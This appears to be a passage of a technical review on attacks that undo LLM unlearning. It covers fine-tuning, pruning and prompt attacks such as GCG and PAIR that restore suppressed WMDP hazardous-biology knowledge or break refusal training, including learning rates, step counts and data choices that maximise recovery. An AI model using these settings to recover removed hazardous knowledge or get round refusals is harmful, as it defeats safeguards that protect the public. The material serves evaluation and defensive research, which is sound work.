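If unlearning had removed the knowledge, an attacker would have to teach it again, fact by fact. If unlearning has only suppressed it, the attacker just has to reverse whatever change is blocking it, and that change can be very simple. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, study a relative of RMU that trains the model to shift its activations on forget-set text by a fixed vector v, scaled by a constant c:

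$$h_{\text{unlearned}} \approx h_{\text{original}} + c\,v$$

Training with a random v lowered Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP from 54.4% to 25.6%, about chance level. But a model that met the training target exactly would keep all the information in its original activations, shifted by the same vector every time, so subtracting that vector would recover them. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may amount to "superficial masking".

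Hu and colleagues argue that unlearning methods that train on outputs do not break the associations between tokens. To show this, they trained a Llama-2 model to memorise lists of first names in which "Mark" repeatedly followed "Anthony". They made the model unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair, then fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". When the pair had occurred seven times in the original data, the model produced it in 8% of tests after 7 fine-tuning steps, 48% after 12 and 100% after 17. When the pair had occurred only once, the model still never produced it after 17 steps. Strongly learned associations seem to be the easiest to bring back.

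Xiao and colleagues offer a more general explanation for the speed of recovery. They recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activations on forget-set text and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the activations vary most across texts. A few directions accounted for most of the variance. Unlearning changed the model mainly along these directions, and fine-tuning reversed these changes more completely than those in other directions, often by more than 90%.

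An example with a single weight shows why variance affects the speed of recovery. Suppose the weight multiplies an input a with mean zero and variance σ², and unlearning has shifted the weight by d. The output is then wrong by ad. The gradient of half the squared error with respect to the weight is a²d, which averages σ²d over many examples. A training step with learning rate η therefore multiplies the shift by 1 − ησ², so the shift shrinks more slowly when the input varies less. After T steps, the fraction that remains is (1 − ησ²)ᵀ, or approximately exp(−ησ²T) when the steps are small.

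Xiao and colleagues derive a formula of the same shape for each direction k in a model's activations, where c is now a constant that depends on the training set-up:

$$\text{recovered fraction}_k \approx 1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

Solving for T gives the number of steps needed to recover a fraction ρ:

$$T = \frac{1}{c\,\sigma_k^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

The number of steps is inversely proportional to the variance, so a direction with a tenth of the variance takes ten times as many steps. The table shows the number of steps for three directions, with c set to 0.1 for illustration.

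| Variance of the direction | Recovered after 50 steps | Steps to recover 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 23 |
| 0.1 | 39% | 230 |
| 0.01 | 5% | 2,303 |

Xiao and colleagues also derive that the squared change unlearning makes along a direction is roughly proportional to the direction's variance. In this example, about 90% of the total squared change would lie along the first direction, 9% along the second and 1% along the third. Fifty steps would then remove about 96% of the total, even though the third direction had hardly moved. This would help explain how Che and colleagues could undo unlearning within 16 steps of fine-tuning. It may also explain why LoRA works so well as an attack, since a low-rank update should be enough to reverse a change concentrated in a few directions.

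The derivation approximates the model as linear around its current weights, which is reasonable only if training changes them little. It also assumes that the attacker's text varies along the same main directions as the forget set, so it does not cover unrelated text. Taken literally, the formula implies that every direction eventually comes back. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that low-variance directions hold details specific to individual passages, so gradients from other passages would mostly cancel out along them, however long the attacker trained.

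One experiment tested the theory by blocking 32 directions from an unlearning loss, so that unlearning had to work through the rest. After fine-tuning, accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions was 31.6% when the highest-variance directions were blocked, 36.9% for a middle band and 37.6% for random directions. The order fits the theory, but the effect is smaller than the paper's headline comparison suggests. That comparison uses the rise in accuracy during the attack, which was 5.7 points for the high-variance case and more than 17 for the other two. But the other two models started at about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and the part of their rise that only brought them back to chance is hardly recovered knowledge.

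### Which text works

How much knowledge fine-tuning recovers depends heavily on the training text. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had unlearned WMDP by gradient ascent and scored 24.7% on WMDP's multiple-choice questions. Training on general background paragraphs about related subjects raised the score to 47.8%, similar paragraphs in German raised it to 43.8%, and gibberish left it almost unchanged at 25.1%.

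Chen and colleagues offer a mechanical explanation. In a linear layer, each weight's gradient has the weight's input activation as a factor, so the weight does not change if the training text does not activate that input. Text on a neighbouring subject activates many of the same inputs as the forgotten topic, so training on it also changes the weights that unlearning altered. Chen and colleagues present this as a first-order argument, and it applies best to the early steps of an attack.

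Text can be related by form as well as by subject. Yoon and colleagues restored forgotten names with questions of the same form about other authors. They argue that the main driver is the repetitive structure of the forget set and that topical relevance plays a limited role. When they broke up that structure before unlearning, benign relearning recovered consistently less. One result from Hu and colleagues' experiment with names also suggests that form matters. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair in every test, but Japanese text ending in "Anthony" restored it in only 9%, no better than gibberish. A list of English female names, which had the right form but not the key word, restored it in 20%.

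The German result shows that the form of the text does not fully determine recovery either, because changing the language lowered the WMDP score by only four points. The difference may arise because the names test required one exact continuation, while a multiple-choice test requires only a preference among four options. To recover as much knowledge as possible, an evaluator should therefore vary both the subject and the form of the text.

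The retain set is particularly important because a developer or customer might train further on it without meaning to restore the forgotten material. Chen and colleagues confirmed Łucki and colleagues' finding that retain-set examples can undo unlearning. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, RMU lowered Zephyr's accuracy from 44.6% to 27.0%, and one epoch on the retain set brought it back to 42.4%. The same attack barely changed the accuracy of models unlearned with gradient ascent, gradient difference or NPO. But those models also scored only about 25% on MMLU, which is chance, so unlearning had destroyed their general ability, and their resistance to the attack is not evidence of successful removal.

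Chen and colleagues also compared three attack sets on TOFU: the retain set, the forget set and the two together. They measured extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the evaluator must supply before the model completes the rest word for word. If the model needs the first 15 tokens of a 20-token answer, the score is 0.25. The table gives results for a three-billion-parameter Llama model that was made to forget 10% of the authors. The reference model was never trained on those authors.

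| Method | After unlearning | Retain set | Forget set | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Gradient difference | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| NPO | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| RMU | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.81 |

RMU looks as robust as the reference model under either attack set alone, but it has the highest score of any method when the attacker uses both. For the gradient ascent model, training on the retain set restored far more than training on the forget set did. Unlearning had reduced this model's utility to zero, and training on the retain set repaired its general abilities and brought back much of the forgotten text.

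The combined attack also trains for more steps. Each attack runs for one epoch, which is only about 50 steps on the forget set. Some of the combined set's advantage may therefore come from the extra steps, since the forget set alone might have restored much more over several epochs. Extra steps cannot be the whole explanation, because the retain set alone had even less effect on RMU.

### Learning rate, optimiser and training length

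Chen and colleagues varied the attack's settings on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, using the forget and retain sets together. They compared NPO, RMU and their own pruning method, FRP, which sets to zero the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. FRP lowers utility a lot. Before the attack, it was 0.41, compared with 0.59 for the reference model. The scores below are again for extraction strength, and all runs used AdamW, a standard optimiser.

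| Attack setting | Reference | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| **One epoch, learning rate:** | | | | |
| 0.000005 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.00001 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 0.00002 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 0.00005 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 0.0001 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| **Learning rate 0.00001, epochs:** | | | | |
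| 2 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Recovery rises and then falls as the learning rate increases. At 0.000005, the weights barely move and every model looks robust. At 0.0001, training damages the models so badly that even the reference model's utility drops from 0.59 to 0.45, and they all look robust again. The best learning rate also differs between methods. RMU recovered most at 0.00002, while NPO and FRP recovered slightly more at 0.00005. An evaluator who uses a single learning rate could therefore measure close to the maximum recovery for one method and far less than the maximum for another.

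The effect of a learning rate also depends on the optimiser. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, while AdamW and Adagrad rescale the steps according to the size of past gradients. At a learning rate of 0.0001, SGD left the RMU model's score at 0.04, while AdamW raised it to 0.13 but seriously damaged utility. Adagrad raised it to 0.60 with utility intact. Adafactor damaged every model so much that its results cannot be used to measure recovery. Chen and colleagues tried five optimiser settings at this rate and judged that three did not count as attacks.

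They also varied the fine-tuning data, keeping one epoch at a learning rate of 0.00001. The NPO model's extraction strength rose from 0.085 to 0.137 with the forget and retain sets together, 0.111 with an equal mix of the two, 0.099 with the forget set and general text, and 0.097 with the retain set alone. A paraphrased forget set left it at 0.084. This partly reflects the measure, which requires the exact wording and would rise little if the model recovered the facts in different words. These scores come from a single short epoch, and the same model reached 0.82 after ten epochs on the combined forget and retain sets.

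Chen and colleagues conclude that the knowledge can be recovered after every method if the attacker trains for long enough, but they tested only three methods on one small model, and their attack set included the forgotten text itself. The reference model also rose from 0.06 to 0.37 over ten epochs, so part of the late gains must be new learning. The early epochs separate the methods better. RMU reached 0.46 after one epoch, when the reference model had barely moved, while NPO and FRP each needed more than five epochs to get that far.

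## The 2025 test of whether tampering predicts other attacks

Fine-tuning an unlearned model shows what someone with the weights could recover. Che and colleagues tested whether tampering results also help evaluators estimate what API users could recover with prompts.

Tampering attacks could help assess a model's vulnerability to prompting attacks in two ways. A tampering attack *predicts* prompting attacks if it recovers more knowledge from the models that they also recover more from. It *exceeds* them if it recovers at least as much as they do from each model. An attack can do one without the other. For example, an attack that raised every model's score by exactly 40 points would exceed nearly all prompting attacks, but it would predict nothing, because the increase would be the same whether a model was easy or hard to prompt.

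### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

Each of the eight unlearning methods trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,600 passages from WMDP's biology forget set, with up to 1,600 passages of Wikipedia text as the retain set. Four of the methods were gradient difference, RMU, ELM and TAR. RMU+LAT adds an adversary that perturbs the model's activations on forget-set text during training, so the unlearning has to work despite the perturbation. Representation noising (RepNoise) pushes activations on hazardous text towards random noise. Representation rerouting (RR) trains the model to produce activations on forget-set text that are at right angles to the original ones. PB&J looks for projections of the activations that do the most damage on the forget set and the least elsewhere.

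Che and colleagues saved eight copies of the model at even intervals during each training run, which gave 64 models at different stages of unlearning. They also included a version of TAR that its developers had already released. All 65 models descend from one base model, and copies from the same run resemble each other, so they provide weaker evidence than 65 independent models would. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the models are not independent and use the p-values in their charts only as a rough guide.

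They attacked every model in eleven ways. The table gives the number of forward passes (runs of the model on a batch of text) each attack needed. For fine-tuning, it gives the number of training steps, each with one forward and one backward pass.

| Attack | What it does | Passes or steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Input-space** | | |
| GCG | Gradient-guided search for text | 5,120–25,600 |
| AutoPrompt | An older gradient-guided search | 2,560–12,800 |
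| BEAST | Search guided by perplexity | 630 |
| PAIR (modified) | A language model writes and revises the text | 1,920 |
| Human prompt | A fixed, hand-written introduction | 0 |
| **Tampering** | | |
| Embedding perturbation | Changes the embeddings of the test's opening line | 600 |
| Latent perturbation | Changes the activations at layer 5 for the same line | 600 |
| Pruning | Deletes the 15% of weights that matter least | 224 |
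| Benign fine-tuning | Trains a LoRA add-on on Wikipedia text | 50 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Trains a LoRA add-on on biology papers | 16–50 |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains all the weights on biology papers | 1–25 |

In this pruning attack, the evaluator deletes the least important weights overall, as a user might do to make a model run faster. Łucki and colleagues instead pruned neurons that mattered only for the forget set.

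Every attack made the same change to every question, so Che and colleagues had to modify two of the published attacks. They placed BEAST's text between the question and the answer options so that the search could not use the options, and they had PAIR write one addition for all questions instead of rewriting each one. They also tried translation and prompts with many worked examples, but dropped both because they consistently failed.

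None of the unlearning methods involved training against the five input-space attacks, so Che and colleagues treat these attacks as stand-ins for ones nobody has thought of yet. This is a generous reading, since all five use well-known techniques and a new attack may have less in common with them.

### Scoring the unlearning itself

Che and colleagues score each method on how much it forgot, minus any loss of utility. If M is the original model and M′ the unlearned one, the unlearning score is

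$$S_{\text{unlearn}}(M') = \frac{\big[S_{\text{WMDP}}(M) - S_{\text{WMDP}}(M')\big] - \big[S_{\text{utility}}(M) - S_{\text{utility}}(M')\big]}{S_{\text{WMDP}}(M) - S_{\text{WMDP}}(\text{rand})}$$

The first bracket is the fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy and the second is the fall in utility. The denominator is the largest fall in accuracy that unlearning could aim for, from the original accuracy to the 25% expected from guessing. The original model scores 0, and a model that guesses on WMDP-Bio but loses no utility scores 1.

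Utility is a weighted average of three tests. MMLU and AGIEval, which both consist of multiple-choice questions, each count for a quarter. MT-Bench counts for half because it is the only one that measures fluency. The scores for RR are:

| Test | Weight | Original model | RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1/4 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| AGIEval | 1/4 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| MT-Bench | 1/2 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| **Utility** | | **0.6525** | **0.6425** |

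RR lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and cost 0.01 of utility, so its unlearning score is

$$\frac{(0.70 - 0.26) - (0.6525 - 0.6425)}{0.70 - 0.25} = \frac{0.43}{0.45} \approx 0.96$$

This was the highest score of the eight methods. ELM scored 0.95, PB&J 0.85, RMU 0.84, RepNoise 0.78 and RMU+LAT 0.73. Gradient difference and TAR scored only 0.17 and 0.09, mainly because their models could barely write fluent text. For each method, Che and colleagues reported results for the checkpoint with the highest score.

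The formula does not account for attacks, and RR's accuracy depended heavily on which attack was used. The best input attack raised RR's WMDP-Bio accuracy from 26% to 28%, recovering 2 of the 44 points lost, or about 5%. The best tampering attack raised it to 66%, recovering 40 of the 44 points, or about 91%. The table compares RR with three other methods.

| Method | After unlearning | After best input attack | After best tampering attack | Share, input | Share, tampering |
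|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 5% | 91% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 3% | 85% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 2% | 88% |
| RMU+LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 18% | 84% |

Che and colleagues trained three of the eight methods (gradient difference, ELM and RR) as LoRA add-ons. These have the three highest recovered shares under tampering, from 91% to 102%, while the other five range from 19% to 88%. This could be a coincidence, and the gap between RR and RepNoise is within rounding error, but the pattern fits Xiao and colleagues' account, in which fine-tuning quickly reverses changes concentrated in a few directions.

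### Eleven attacks, three dimensions

To find out how much the attacks have in common, Che and colleagues built a matrix with one row for each of the 65 models and one column for each of the eleven attacks. The entry A_ij is the rise in model i's WMDP-Bio accuracy under attack j. They subtracted each column's average Ā_j and multiplied each row by the square root of that model's unlearning score s_i:

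$$\tilde A_{ij} = \sqrt{s_i}\,\big(A_{ij} - \bar A_j\big)$$

The weighting gives little influence to models that had barely unlearned anything or that unlearning had ruined. Principal component analysis then reduces the matrix to a few combined measures, called components, that reproduce most of its variation. Three components explained 89% of the variation. If the attacks were unrelated and varied equally, three components would explain three elevenths, or about 27%.

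Che and colleagues call this a low-dimensional robustness subspace and take it to mean that the attacks exploit models through related mechanisms. There are two other reasons to expect such a result. First, an attack can recover only what unlearning removed, so models that lost more can gain more under every attack. Second, the analysis did not rescale the columns. Fine-tuning can move scores by 40 points and prompting usually moves them by only a few, so the two columns for adversarial fine-tuning (LoRA or full fine-tuning on biology papers, as opposed to benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia text) probably account for much of the total variation. The first component does seem to separate these two attacks from the other nine.

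The input-space attacks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with one another, so a model that was vulnerable to one was usually vulnerable to the rest. The tampering attacks correlated more weakly and less consistently, both with one another and with the input-space attacks. When Che and colleagues grouped the attacks by similarity, pruning and benign fine-tuning clustered with the input-space attacks that do not use gradients. LoRA and full fine-tuning were less similar to each other than the input-space attacks were to the latent-space ones.

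### Which attacks predict and which exceed

The rise in score under each of four tampering attacks (embedding perturbation, latent perturbation, pruning and benign fine-tuning) correlated positively with the rise under input-space attacks, again with models weighted by unlearning score.

Only the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks exceeded input-space attacks. For each model, Che and colleagues compared the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning with the best of the five input-space attacks. Fine-tuning did as well or better on 64 of the 65 models. They call the result a conservative estimate, which is a weaker claim than a formal upper bound because it rests on these test results.

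A tampering attack that recovers more than input attacks may not predict how much they recover, as RR and RMU+LAT show. The best tampering attack recovered 40 points from RR and 32 from RMU+LAT, which suggests that RR is more vulnerable. But the best input attack recovered only 2 points from RR and 7 from RMU+LAT. Across the best checkpoints of all eight methods, the correlation between the points recovered by the two kinds of attack is only about 0.4, calculated from the rounded scores.

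An evaluator should therefore use pruning or benign fine-tuning to compare how vulnerable models are to prompts, and adversarial fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of the worst case. That estimate can be far above what prompts achieve. For RR, it was 20 times the largest rise from any prompt. A developer who required models to resist fine-tuning before offering them through an API would have to reject every method in the study that preserved utility.

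The count of 64 out of 65 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because there are only eight trials if each method counts as one. If the rule failed for 31% of methods, there would still be a 5% chance of a perfect record on eight, so the study cannot rule out a substantial failure rate among new methods.

The original model, which is not one of the 65, shows that the rule can fail. The best input attack raised its score by five points, but the best tampering attack raised it by only one, to 71%, because the model had no lost knowledge for fine-tuning to restore. The rule is therefore likely to be least reliable for models that have unlearned little, where evaluators need it least. The original model's five-point rise also puts smaller input-space results in doubt, such as RR's two-point rise under prompting, since it happened without any lost knowledge to recover.

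### A private attack

Che and colleagues chose both the tampering attacks and the five input-space attacks, so they could have favoured a combination that worked well together. They therefore repeated the comparison with a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The co-authors from the institute knew how the attack worked, but the others had no access to it.

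Fine-tuning did at least as well as the private attack on 60 of the 65 models. The comparison was easier than before in one respect, because fine-tuning had to match only one attack instead of the best of five. But the number of exceptions rose from one to five, so the private attack must have recovered more from some models than any of the public attacks did. The predictive correlations were also weaker, and only pruning and benign fine-tuning were still clearly correlated with the private attack's success.

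This is the study's best evidence about unforeseen attacks, because the people who chose the tampering attacks could not have adapted them to this one. It supports a weaker version of the original finding, in which adversarial fine-tuning usually recovers more than an unfamiliar prompting attack but fails to about one time in thirteen.

### What tampering adds to prompting results

An evaluator will normally run some prompting attacks anyway, so Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering adds information to them. They used linear regression to predict y, the largest rise in score that any input-space attack achieved on a model, from the rises x₁ to x_k under a few chosen attacks:

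$$\hat y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k$$

They fitted the coefficients β on models from seven of the eight unlearning methods and tested the prediction on models from the remaining one, repeating this until each method had been left out once. This imitates the situation of an evaluator who receives a model trained in an unfamiliar way. They also withheld each input-space attack from the predictors in turn, counting the private attack as the sixth.

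Allowing tampering attacks among the four predictors raised r, the correlation between predicted and actual values, from 0.77 to 0.83. The appendix chart of these results shows R², the share of variance explained, instead of r, so it is unclear which measure the figures represent. The gain is modest either way, with the share of variance explained rising from 59% to 69% if the figures are correlations, or from 77% to 83% if they are already R² values.

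Part of the gain may also come from comparing the best set of predictors drawn only from input-space attacks with the best set drawn from all the attacks. The second group of sets includes every set in the first, so its best result can never be worse. It also has many more chances to do well by luck, because with one input-space attack hidden, there are 5 ways to choose four predictors from the remaining input-space attacks and 330 ways to choose four from all the attacks.

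A related result has the same weakness. Che and colleagues note that the five sets of three attacks that predicted the worst case with the smallest error each include at least one tampering attack. With six tampering attacks and six input attacks, 200 of the 220 possible sets of three include a tampering attack, so five sets drawn at random would all include one about 62% of the time. The smallest error was 0.045, which presumably means 4.5 percentage points. The best input attack raised the scores of five of the eight best checkpoints by only one or two points, so an error of that size makes it hard to tell a resistant model from a moderately vulnerable one.

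Tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions of *average* success across the input-space attacks. Che and colleagues suggest that input-space attacks predict one another well because they work in similar ways, and that tampering is more useful for predicting the worst case because it works differently. The lack of a consistent gain for the average is also some evidence that the worst-case gain does not come purely from having more sets to choose from.

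The 2025 paper argues that the regression probably understates the value of tampering. GCG and AutoPrompt were the two most effective input-space attacks, and their results had a correlation of 0.88, so when one was hidden the other was a good substitute. An evaluator's suite might include nothing so similar to a new real-world attack. This is a fair point, but a very unfamiliar attack might also be harder to predict from tampering, as the weaker correlations with the private attack suggest.

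### A different biology test

All of these results concern WMDP-Bio, so Che and colleagues checked whether the tampering results carried over to the UK AI Security Institute's own test of hazardous biology capabilities. Across the unlearned models, scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.64, so scores on one test account for only about 41% of the variation in the other.

This correlation complicates the check. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the other, so a tampering attack might appear to predict the institute's scores just because both depend on how much biology the model still has. Che and colleagues removed this effect by first predicting each model's score on the institute's test from its score on WMDP-Bio. They then asked whether the tampering results predicted the residual, which is the part of the score that this prediction missed:

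$$e_i = S_{\text{AISI},i} - \big(a + b\,S_{\text{WMDP},i}\big)$$

Here a and b are the fitted coefficients. The correlations were weak for every tampering attack except pruning and benign fine-tuning. Che and colleagues conclude that tampering can help predict how new attacks perform on the same test, but not necessarily on a different one. An evaluator worried about a particular kind of hazardous knowledge therefore needs to run the attacks on a test of that knowledge.

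### Recovery by method, and the claim of 16 steps

The best tampering attack raised accuracy by 31 to 47 points for seven of the eight methods, but by only 8 points for TAR, from 28% to 36%. The TAR scores come from Che and colleagues' main results table, and are slightly inconsistent with their report that one of nine fine-tuning runs raised TAR's accuracy by more than 10 points.

The paper's abstract states that fine-tuning can easily undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps, and the main text adds that every fine-tuning run used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. The appendix lists the settings for the nine runs:

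| Run | Training text | Examples | Learning rate | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full 1 | Forget set | 400 | 0.00002 | 25 |
| Full 2 | Forget set | 64 | 0.00002 | 16 |
| Full 3 | Biology retain set | 64 | 0.00005 | 2 |
| Full 4 | Biology retain set | 64 | 0.00005 | 1 |
| LoRA 1 | Forget set | 400 | 0.00005 | 50 |
| LoRA 2 | Biology retain set | 400 | 0.00005 | 50 |
| LoRA 3 | Forget set | 64 | 0.0001 | 16 |
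| LoRA 4 | Biology retain set | 64 | 0.0001 | 16 |
| Benign | Wikipedia | 400 | 0.00005 | 50 |

Four of the nine runs exceed both limits. The first full fine-tuning run may be longer than listed, since two epochs over 400 examples in batches of 16 would take 50 steps, not 25. The paper's compute comparison also conflicts with the listed runs. It gives 1 to 16 passes for every kind of fine-tuning, but the only listed benign fine-tuning run took 50 steps.

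In *Model Manipulation Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Unlearning*, an earlier workshop version of the study, Che, Casper and colleagues reported that unlearning could be undone within 50 steps of LoRA fine-tuning, which agrees with the table. The 16-step limit fits the study's separate experiments on refusal training, where no run exceeded 16 steps or 64 examples.

The general claim still holds for most methods despite this discrepancy because of the shortest run, "Full 4", which took a single step on 64 passages from the retain set of non-hazardous biology papers. That run raised accuracy by more than 25 points on six of the eight methods, and a single update on such text could hardly have taught the model that much. The claim is less certain for benign fine-tuning, since the only run on Wikipedia text took 50 steps.

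### The same test on refusal training

Che and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine existing models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Eight had been trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ninth had been trained to comply with any request. The researchers measured how much each attack increased compliance with harmful requests, as scored by an automatic grader.

Fine-tuning matched or beat the best of the five input-space attacks on eight of the nine models. The exception was the model trained to comply. The same happened with the original model in the unlearning experiment, since neither model had any suppressed behaviour for fine-tuning to restore.

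The correlations did not carry over, as Che and colleagues found no clear relationship between the success of tampering attacks and that of input-space attacks, though nine models are too few to establish one or rule it out. Three components explained 96% of the variation, which is less impressive than it sounds because a matrix with nine rows has at most eight components once its columns are centred.

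They then tried Cascade, a private attack from Haize Labs, a company that tests AI systems. Cascade uses several turns of conversation, while all the other attacks use one. Tampering success correlated with Cascade's success, but fine-tuning did not generally exceed it, so fine-tuning did not give a conservative estimate for the strongest prompting attack in the study. Che and colleagues attribute this to Cascade being both state-of-the-art and multi-turn, but the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. They did not run Cascade on the unlearned models, so the counts of 64 and 60 out of 65 do not show how fine-tuning compares with a strong multi-turn attack at recovering unlearned knowledge.

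### A later comparison

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, also compare relearning and prompting, though that was not the purpose of their work. Unlearning methods are sensitive to their settings, so developers often have to train many versions to find a good one. Yang and colleagues propose averaging the weights of a few versions instead. Averaging could bring back some of the forgotten knowledge, so they attacked both the averaged models and the conventionally tuned ones they were meant to replace.

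The test used a three-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned 10% of the fictitious authors in the TOFU dataset. The three unlearning methods were gradient difference, weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which gives less weight to tokens the model has already forgotten, and LUNAR, which steers activations on the forget set towards those the model produces when it does not know an answer. One attack translated the questions into French, another used two published jailbreak prompts, and a third fine-tuned the model on the forget set for one epoch.

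The table gives the results for the conventionally tuned models. The score combines four measures of forgetting on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means the model has forgotten more.

| Method | No attack | French translation | Jailbreak prompts | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 7.57 | 7.34 | 7.41 | 6.18 |
| WGA | 8.71 | 8.59 | 8.57 | 7.09 |
| LUNAR | 7.48 | 7.48 | 7.40 | 6.13 |

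Relearning lowered the score by 1.35 to 1.63 points, while neither prompting attack lowered it by more than 0.23. Relearning was also the strongest attack on all six models made by averaging weights. The test used a different dataset, a smaller model and two methods that Che and colleagues did not test, and its result agrees with their finding.

It is a weak test of the finding, however, because both prompting attacks were mild. Neither involved searching for a better prompt, and Che and colleagues had dropped translation from their own suite because it never worked. A search like GCG might have narrowed the gap.

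Relearning also used the forgotten text, so some of the change could be new learning. Extraction strength rose from 0.08 to 0.25 for the gradient difference model, from 0.04 to 0.15 for LUNAR and from 0.05 to 0.11 for WGA. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, one epoch of training on the same forget set added 0.02 to the score of a reference model of the same size. If the training settings were similar, new learning would explain little of the rise for gradient difference and LUNAR, but could explain a larger part of it for WGA.

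Yang and colleagues also ran the relearning attack on MUSE's collection of Harry Potter books. One epoch of relearning raised the gradient difference model's score for reproducing the text word for word from 0 to 36 out of 100. For NPO, the score rose from 10 to 69. These increases are harder to interpret because Yang and colleagues did not compare them with results from a model that had never been trained on the books.

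## When a tampering result is an upper bound and when it is not

Some writers treat the results of tampering attacks as an upper bound on what a model can be made to do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that ordinary prompting tests give only a lower bound on worst-case behaviour and that tampering simulations give "tighter upper bounds". Che and colleagues mostly use the weaker term "conservative estimate", although an appendix describes tampering attacks as effective for "bounding worst-case vulnerabilities".

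Whether a tampering result is an upper bound or only an estimate matters for decisions based on it. Suppose a model scores 30% on WMDP-Bio after fine-tuning. If that is an upper bound, no prompt can raise the score above 30%, but if it is only an estimate, an undiscovered prompt might.

### What a suite can prove

Let s(a) be the unlearned model's score under attack a. A class of attacks C, such as all prompts of up to 1,000 tokens, has a worst case, which is the highest score that any attack in the class could reach:

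$$W(C) = \max_{a \in C} s(a)$$

An evaluator can run only a limited suite S of attacks from that class and report the best result:

$$\hat W(S) = \max_{a \in S} s(a) \;\le\; W(C)$$

The inequality always holds, because the best score from a few attacks cannot exceed the best score from all attacks. Adding attacks to the suite can narrow the gap. The inequality also holds for recovery, which is the score minus the model's score before the attack, because the score before the attack is constant.

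For classifiers, *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) identifies two reasons why measured risk falls short of true risk. Tests usually allow only small changes to an input, although an attacker could make others, and the paper gives an example in which the measured risk is 0 and the true risk is 1. The tests also search for inputs that maximise a stand-in, such as a training loss, instead of the harm itself. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) warned that a model can improve on such tests without becoming any safer. Their new attacks, built from gradient-free search methods, reduced the accuracy of several then-recent defences to nearly zero.

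Now let P be the class of all prompts and T a class of tampering attacks. When a developer publishes the weights, attackers can use everything in T, so the relevant worst case is W(T), and any measured tampering result is a lower bound on it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* addresses this situation, so the developers it covers should not treat a tampering result as an upper bound on what attackers can do. A tampering result could be an upper bound only on W(P), the worst case when users can only send the model text.

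### The two conditions

A tampering result is certain to be an upper bound on W(P) if the tampering class contains every prompt and the search finds the best attack in that class:

$$P \subseteq T \ \text{ and } \ \hat W_T = W(T) \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \hat W_T \ge W(P)$$

Containment guarantees that the best tampering attack is at least as strong as the best prompt. A perfect search guarantees that the evaluator has found that attack. In practice searches are imperfect, and the result still exceeds W(P) only if the search falls short by no more than the distance between the two worst cases:

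$$W(T) - \hat W_T \;\le\; W(T) - W(P)$$

For example, suppose that the best possible prompt would raise a model's score to 50% and the best possible tampering attack would raise it to 70%. A tampering search that reaches 60% overestimates the danger from prompts, and one that reaches 45% underestimates it. An evaluator who sees only the search's score cannot tell which case applies.

Computing W(P) directly is not a realistic alternative. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best text prompt for a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Deciding whether a prompt with a given loss exists is also NP-hard, even for a single question and answer. The proof uses specially constructed transformers, so it does not show that the search is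 hard for any particular model. It does rule out a fast algorithm that works for every transformer, unless P = NP.

Real upper bounds do exist for narrower classes of attack. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) derives one from a model's robustness R, roughly how often its output stays the same throughout a small neighbourhood of the input. The vulnerability V, the chance that an attack causes an undesirable output, then satisfies

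$$V \le 1 - R$$

The bound assumes that every attack stays inside the neighbourhood and that every undesirable output differs from the output on the unaltered input. An attack can then succeed only where the output changes, which gives the inequality. Jailbreak prompts are not small changes to an input, so the bound does not cover them.

### Embedding attacks contain every prompt but can miss the best one

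An unrestricted embedding attack meets the containment condition because every prompt of a given length is a point in the space it searches. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) ran such attacks with no limit on perturbation size. Their results can be used to check how good the search was.

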